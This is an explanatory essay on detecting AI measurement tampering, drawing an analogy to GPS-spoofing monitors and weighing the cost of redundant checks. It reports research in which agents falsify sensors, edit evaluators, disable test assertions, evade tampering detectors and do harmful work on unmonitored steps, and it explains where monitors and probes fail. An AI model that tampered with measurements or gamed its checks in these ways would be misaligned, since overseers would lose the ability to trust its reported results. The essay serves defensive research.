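### The traces of failed attempts

Roger and colleagues think tampering may be easier to detect than other hidden knowledge because failed attempts leave evidence. If an AI hacks one of two cameras in the vault, the videos contradict each other. If it hacks both but one of the fakes is poor, people can see something is wrong. An honest plan that fails usually leaves no contradiction, because the diamond is gone and both cameras show an empty pedestal. Tampering attempts that partly fail therefore provide examples of tampering that nobody has to label by hand.

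Researchers also hope to detect tampering by examining why the measurements agree. When a diamond is really there, all three sensors agree because of it, and a predictor might calculate the diamond's presence once and derive all three readings from that. In a fake positive, each reading has a separate cause, so the predictor's calculations might differ even though the readings are the same.

A failed tampering attempt leaves strong evidence only in the diamond programs and the stories. In the text properties dataset, the measurements can disagree by chance. In the function dataset, an honest program with a mistake often passes some tests and fails others. The methods did worst on these two datasets, as the argument predicts. But the language models were also worse at predicting the measurements there, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80 for the combined measurement, against more than 0.9 on the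 other two. Probing a model for the truth may fail simply because the model predicts the measurements poorly. Roger and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the failures come from a real weakness in the methods or an unrealistic feature of the datasets.

The probe for evidence of tampering did fail on one variation of the stories, in which the researchers added a passage stating whether the auditor would find inconsistencies or other evidence of tampering. The probe could learn to recognise that the auditor would find evidence, rather than that someone had tampered, and a plan that fools the auditor completely leaves no evidence to find. Training an entire model from scratch on the same distinction worked much better, with some versions scoring 0.90 to 0.95. The researchers regard the added passage as unrealistic.

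An agent trained for reward could also stop producing the examples of partial tampering needed to train the probe. Inconsistent measurements earn no reward, so training favours either honest success or complete tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest having people create these examples, or generating them with a separately trained copy of the model in a safer environment.

Signs of attempted tampering can also come from outsiders. If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI successfully defends them, those signs are present even though the diamond is safe and the readings are true. The argument from failed attempts gives no way to distinguish this case from successful tampering.

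### What later work has tested

Other researchers were slow to take up the benchmark. Someone who had used it later wrote in a forum comment that they were disappointed the paper had only two citations by then. The commenter also doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. If that is right, even a perfect tampering detector would help with only a minority of these tasks.

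In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the benchmark's creators defend work on tampering detection, which is narrower than the general problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. They think detecting tampering is more likely to work, though they agree that solving the general problem would be worth more.

At least one later method has been tested on the benchmark itself. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the ambiguity in the trusted set, where "the diamond is there" and "the sensors report a diamond" fit the data equally well. The method trains two or more classifiers that agree on the labelled examples, finds the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree there more confidently. Ideally, one classifier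 ends up tracking the diamond and another the sensors.

Daniels and colleagues report "competitive performance" at detecting measurement tampering without using the untrusted measurements. This suggests that a detector can work without readings that an agent may have falsified.

The method still needs outside information. The designer has to assume a minimum share of cases in which the classifiers should disagree, much like a fault hypothesis in navigation. In tests on six other datasets, the method did poorly when the real share was below that minimum. Someone also has to decide which classifier is tracking the diamond. Daniels and colleagues suggest using a few correctly labelled examples from the new situation, but these may be impossible to get in a real case of tampering.

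Most other recent work is about reading hidden knowledge from models in different settings. The research group EleutherAI trained "quirky" models that answered questions accurately when the prompt began with the name Alice and followed an unreliable rule when it began with Bob. A detector of unusual internal states separated the two behaviours with an average AUROC of 0.95. When EleutherAI trained another model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same way, the detector did much worse on every kind of task except arithmetic. The internal states for Alice and Bob were closer together in that model, which explained the difference well.

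Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) confirmed the pattern in a fuller study of quirky models, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They tried many kinds of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They think the approach may suit low-stakes uses but needs more work before anyone relies on it for high-stakes ones.

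Newer methods try to extract more information from the model than a single probe can. *MechELK* (2026) locates internal features that seem to carry knowledge, tests whether they have a causal effect, and amplifies them. It reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases in which the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the first leaves out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a model under several levels of oversight, so that developers can later ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. These results make it more plausible that models contain usable information that their answers omit. But a detection rate measured on wrong answers to factual questions does not carry over to tampering in which every sensor indicates success.

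### Internal state as a reference channel

In the navigators' terms, these methods treat the predictor's internal state as another reference channel. If the sensors show that the diamond is safe but the probe detects signs of tampering, the disagreement raises the alarm. Nobody appears to have analysed the probe this way, so what follows is an untested comparison.

The laws of motion tie an inertial unit's readings to the vehicle's movement, but no comparable law requires a network that predicts sensor readings to represent the true state of the vault. The network might compute the diamond's location and derive the readings from that, or it might use shortcuts that never involve the diamond. Roger and colleagues tried to build datasets that would force the first kind of calculation, but they acknowledge that no simple test can confirm that a model uses it. For the function dataset, they suspect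 the predictor may only check whether the lines of code each test runs contain an error.

The probe also depends on the suspect measurements far more than an inertial unit does. A gyroscope still senses rotation by itself even when its calibration is corrupted. The predictor, however, learns from the sensor readings, including the falsified ones, so its internal state is certain to contain a strong signal for "all the sensors report success". A probe meant to find the diamond can easily find that signal instead and would then confirm whatever the sensors report.

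The probe's errors are also much harder to measure than an accelerometer's. A designer can measure a probe's errors on trusted cases, but the probe is meant for untrusted ones, where nobody knows the right answers. One model's error rate may also be a poor guide to another's, as the change from Mistral to Llama in EleutherAI's tests shows. Without reliable error statistics, the designer has no basis for calculating a protection level.

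Training against the probe could make tampering harder to detect. Unlike a gyroscope's reading, a network's internal state changes whenever training changes the network's behaviour. If the same model both acts and supplies the internal state, and a tampering alarm lowers its reward, training may favour internal states that do not trigger the alarm. Keeping the predictor separate and fixed would prevent this, but the agent could still learn to choose actions that the predictor misjudges, as the agent in the simulated world of movable blocks learned to evade its tampering detector. Roger and colleagues used examples fixed in advance, so their scores measure detection before an agent has had any chance to adapt. They suggest testing agents trained to avoid detection in future work.

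## What redundant measurements cost

Airliners usually carry inertial units already to feed their flight controls and displays, so checking satellite positions against inertial data mainly requires new software. According to *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems*, Honeywell's monitor can run on top of any navigation system whose filter takes in raw satellite measurements. Testing takes more work, and one trial of false accelerations took 3,800 simulated flights. Someone building a drone or a car also has to buy the sensors, and an AI developer may have to invent the second measurement.

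### How good the inertial sensor has to be

Inertial units come in grades, and the navigation-grade units in airliners cost far more than the automotive-grade units in cars. The designers of the monitor that detects a spoofer's tracking error compared several grades in simulation, using these specifications:

| | Navigation | Low tactical | Automotive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer noise (m/s per √hour) | 0.014 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
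| Gyroscope bias instability (degrees per hour) | 0.0035 | 0.3 | 7 |

The automotive and navigation-grade units' accelerometers differ by a factor of 13, and their gyroscopes by a factor of 2,000. But the automotive unit did almost as well as the navigation-grade one, including against a spoofer who tracked the aircraft to within 2 centimetres. A hypothetical unit with 100 times the automotive unit's accelerometer noise did much worse.

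The monitor compares the two systems twice a second, so the inertial prediction has only half a second to drift. Random accelerometer noise of strength $W$ produces a position error with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{W\,t^{3/2}}{\sqrt 3}$$

after a time $t$. Over half a second, that is about 0.6 millimetres for the automotive unit. The simulated receiver's carrier-phase measurements had random noise of 3 millimetres, so a better accelerometer would hardly have improved the comparison. With 100 times the noise, the error is 6 centimetres, which hides a tracking error of 2 centimetres.

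Gyroscope quality matters after the alarm, when the aircraft has to navigate without satellites. A gyroscope bias $\varepsilon$ makes the computed tilt increasingly wrong, so the system counts part of gravity as horizontal acceleration. The position error grows as $\tfrac{1}{6}g\varepsilon t^3$. If the bias stayed constant at the value in the table, the automotive unit would be off by 12 metres after one minute and about 12 kilometres after ten. The navigation-grade unit would be off by about 6 metres after ten minutes. A cheap unit can therefore raise the alarm but cannot replace the satellites for long.

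### False alarms and lost service

A false alarm makes the system discard good satellite data. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets more attacks through. In the earlier example with one number, the satellite and inertial positions normally differed with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The table shows that example at three false-alarm rates, assuming one test a second (86,400 a day) and five minutes without satellite data after each false alarm.

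| False-alarm rate per test | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Average service lost per day | Chance that one test misses a 30-metre offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 m | 86 a day | 7 hours | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 22 m | 0.9 a day | 4 minutes | 6% |
| 1 in 10 million | 27 m | 1 every 116 days | 3 seconds | 25% |

At one test a second, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 produces a false alarm nearly every day. If the vehicle met a spoofer once a year, its crew would get about 315 false alarms for each real attack and would probably learn to ignore them. At the strictest rate, they would get about three. Errors that persist from one test to the next would bunch the false alarms together without changing their average number.

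Running several tests at once makes this worse, because the permitted false-alarm rate has to be split among them. If a new inertial-only solution starts at every satellite update, twice a second, and runs for three minutes, 360 solutions run at once. Splitting a total rate of one in 100,000 equally among them raises each alarm threshold from 4.42 to about 5.56 standard deviations, which makes each test about a quarter less sensitive.

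An aircraft in cruise can continue through a false alarm with little disruption, but one on a precision approach may have to abandon the landing. For an AI developer, false alarms mainly take up staff time. The control runs in *RewardHackingAgents* had a 4.6% mismatch rate. At that rate, a developer who did 1,000 runs a day and investigated every mismatch would have 46 false alarms to explain daily.

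### The running cost of a locked evaluator

Atinafu and Cohen also measured how much longer the runs took under each set of protections. The table gives the increase in median running time compared with leaving everything open.

| Protection | Control agent | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|
| Test data closed to training | Not reported | A few percent |
| Evaluator locked | Not reported | About 25–31% |
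| Both protections | About 2% | About 25–31% |

The lock itself seems to add little running time, since the increase was only about 2% when the agent left the code alone. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to ordinary agents triggering more evaluations, each of which required extra trusted checks. The baseline may also have been artificially fast, because half of the ordinary runs with everything open had an edited evaluator, which might have skipped some of the work.

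If the reported figures are taken at face value, locking the evaluator for 100 ordinary runs takes as much time as 25 to 31 extra runs and prevents about 50 compromised scores. That is worthwhile if agents tamper half the time, as these two small models did. If they tampered in one run out of 1,000, preventing each compromised score would take as much time as 250 to 310 extra runs. These figures cover only computing time, not the work of writing and maintaining a trusted evaluator.

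### Paying people to read transcripts

A person who reads the record of an agent's work can catch some cheating that a second score would miss. Nobody appears to have published what this costs per transcript, but the cheating rates that Hamin and Edelman report allow a rough estimate of how much reading it takes. If a share $r$ of transcripts contains cheating, a reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one case has to read

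$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

transcripts chosen at random. For the server crashes, found in 4.8% of logs, that is 61 transcripts. For the disabled assertions, found in 0.2%, it is about 1,500. At an assumed 15 minutes each, the first search takes 15 hours and the second about 375. Both rates are lower bounds, so the true figures could be smaller.

Hamin and Edelman recommend using AI tools to scale up human review. Suppose that two of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and that a screening model performs like the GPT-5 judge in *EvilGenie*, which missed about a sixth of the hacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the other programs. The model would flag about 12 transcripts, ten of them without cheating, and people could read those in three hours instead of spending 250 hours on the whole set. The saving would be large even if the model's error rates were somewhat worse on longer transcripts.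 But if a cheating agent fooled the screening model, no one would read its transcript.

### When seeing the reward has a price

The calculation so far assumes the developer pays for the second measurement. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) instead studies an agent that must pay to see its own reward, which helps to show how many measurements are worth buying. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to pay a fixed price $c$ to see the resulting reward. It earns the reward either way. In a clinical trial, for example, patients get better or worse whether or not anyone pays for the test that measures the change.

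The simplest version is a multi-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards. Its regret over $n$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\big)\right]$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option, $R_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent paid to see it and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ when rewards are free to see. Two nearly equal options are hard to tell apart, and the agent pays the full price for every look even though choosing the wrong one costs little per step.

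A rough calculation gives the same growth rate. After $m$ looks, the agent's error in comparing the options is around $1/\sqrt m$, so the wrong choice could cost about $n/\sqrt m$ in total. Adding the price of looking gives $cm + n/\sqrt m$, which is lowest when

$$m = \left(\frac{n}{2c}\right)^{2/3}$$

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and each look deducts 2 from the total reward, a task of 10,000 steps justifies about 184 looks, and a task 1,000 times as long justifies only 100 times as many.

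Krueger and colleagues show that when each reward reading has a cost, the best strategy is to take readings for a while and then stop for good. If a reading isn't worth taking now, it will be worth even less later, when fewer steps remain in which to use the information. They also note that some rewards are never worth measuring. If an agent has to pass through a corridor whatever it does, knowing the reward there cannot improve its choices. In a test environment with a long corridor that led to a fork, methods that estimated the value of each reading did better because they took no readings in the corridor. They did worse in another environment, where they took readings too often.

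The advice about where to measure could help an auditor, who gains little from checking a reading that cannot change any decision. But the advice to stop measuring is dangerous when tampering is possible, because it assumes that each option's average reward stays the same and that every reading the agent requests is true. An agent whose behaviour changes during training could start tampering after the last check.

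### When some rewards are never visible

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to agents that sometimes cannot see a reward even by accepting a penalty. For example, a household robot might get feedback only when its owner is at home. Spilling water is still bad when the owner is out, so the true reward doesn't change, but the robot receives a blank instead of a number. In the paper's model, a separate process called the monitor determines when the robot can see its reward, and the robot's actions can affect the monitor.

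They tested this on a grid of nine squares. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, stepping on a penalty square cost 10, and each monitored step cost 0.2, so five monitored steps used up the value of reaching the goal. Agents that handled blanks in different ways learned very different behaviour:

- An agent that counted a blank as zero walked over the penalty squares unmonitored, then asked for monitoring when it was about to reach the goal.
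- An agent that learned nothing from steps with a blank kept paying for monitoring. In a version where a button controlled the monitor, it moved at random whenever the monitor was off.
- An agent that learned to predict the reward from earlier readings avoided the penalties and stopped paying once it no longer needed to.

The first result shows a risk of checking only some of an agent's work to save money. If training counts unchecked work as neutral, the agent can gain by doing the harmful part where nobody checks.

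Parisi and colleagues prove that the third method eventually learns the best behaviour if the agent can keep returning to every situation, it can see each reward under some circumstances, and the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. Even then, when the rewards were noisy, an agent that could always see its reward learned up to twice as fast.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) set a limit on how many steps an agent spends behaving poorly when it cannot always see its rewards. The limit grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. With $\rho = 0.05$, it is 20 times as high as when rewards are always visible. They also show that, in a simpler setting, no method can do essentially better. In a test at $\rho = 0.05$, their agent still learned the right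 behaviour, and it needed 30% fewer steps if it knew in advance how the monitor worked. Giving an agent that knowledge could be unwise where tampering is a concern, because the agent would also know when nobody is checking.

Some rewards may never be visible. Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent try for a while to see them, then assume they have the worst possible value. This helps the agent avoid harm but also makes it pass up anything good that it cannot verify.

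Developers can save on measurements by having a neural network predict the missing rewards. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where it received rewards only in the left half. It watered the plants on the right equally well. When the researchers put cacti on the right, where watering them carried a penalty the robot never observed, it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The network's squared error was over two billion times larger for unobserved rewards than for observed ones. The ratio is so large because the error on observed rewards was almost zero, so developers who could check only those rewards would have had no warning of the mistake.

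Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduced such mistakes by training 500 reward models and choosing actions that did well even under the more pessimistic ones. In a further test with unfamiliar plants, the original robot watered one type about four times per episode, and the most cautious version watered it about a fifth as often. The method uses extra computation to make up for some of the missing measurements, but it works only where the models' predictions differ.

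All three papers assume that a visible reward is true. Their results therefore quantify the effect of missing readings, and a developer who also expects false readings has to budget for independent checks as well.

### When more channels stop helping

A developer who can afford several reference channels still has to decide how many to buy. If a tampering attempt defeats each channel with probability $p$, independently of the others, it defeats all $n$ channels with probability $p^n$. For example, an attempt with a one in ten chance of defeating each channel has a one in 1,000 chance of defeating all three in a set of three.

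But a single event may defeat every channel, such as an agent obtaining the password to the machine they all run on. If that happens with probability $q$, the probability that all the channels fail is

$$q + (1-q)\,p^n$$

This can never fall below $q$, however many channels there are. The table uses $p = 10\%$ and $q = 1\%$.

| Channels | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, with a 1% shared cause |
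|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |

Suppose each extra channel adds 25% to running time, the lower figure for a locked evaluator. Over 1,000 runs with tampering, each added channel takes as much time as 250 more runs. The second channel catches 89 cases that the first misses, the third catches another nine, and the fourth catches about one. With three channels in place, halving the rate of shared-cause failures to 0.5% would cut the overall failure rate from 1.10% to 0.60%, while adding a fourth channel would cut it only to about 1.0%.

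Adding satellites can't lower the risk below this floor when a spoofer's fake signals all agree with each other, and neither can adding held-out tests drawn from the same set as the visible ones. Money spent on a different kind of test, or on a separate machine with its own password, reduces $q$ instead of $p^n$.

Measuring $q$ also takes many trials. By the same arithmetic as for false-alarm rates, showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 independent tampering attempts, each caught by at least one channel. The result may not last. If one attempt in 100 defeats every channel and earns a high reward, training will make that kind of attempt more common, and the 1% floor will rise.
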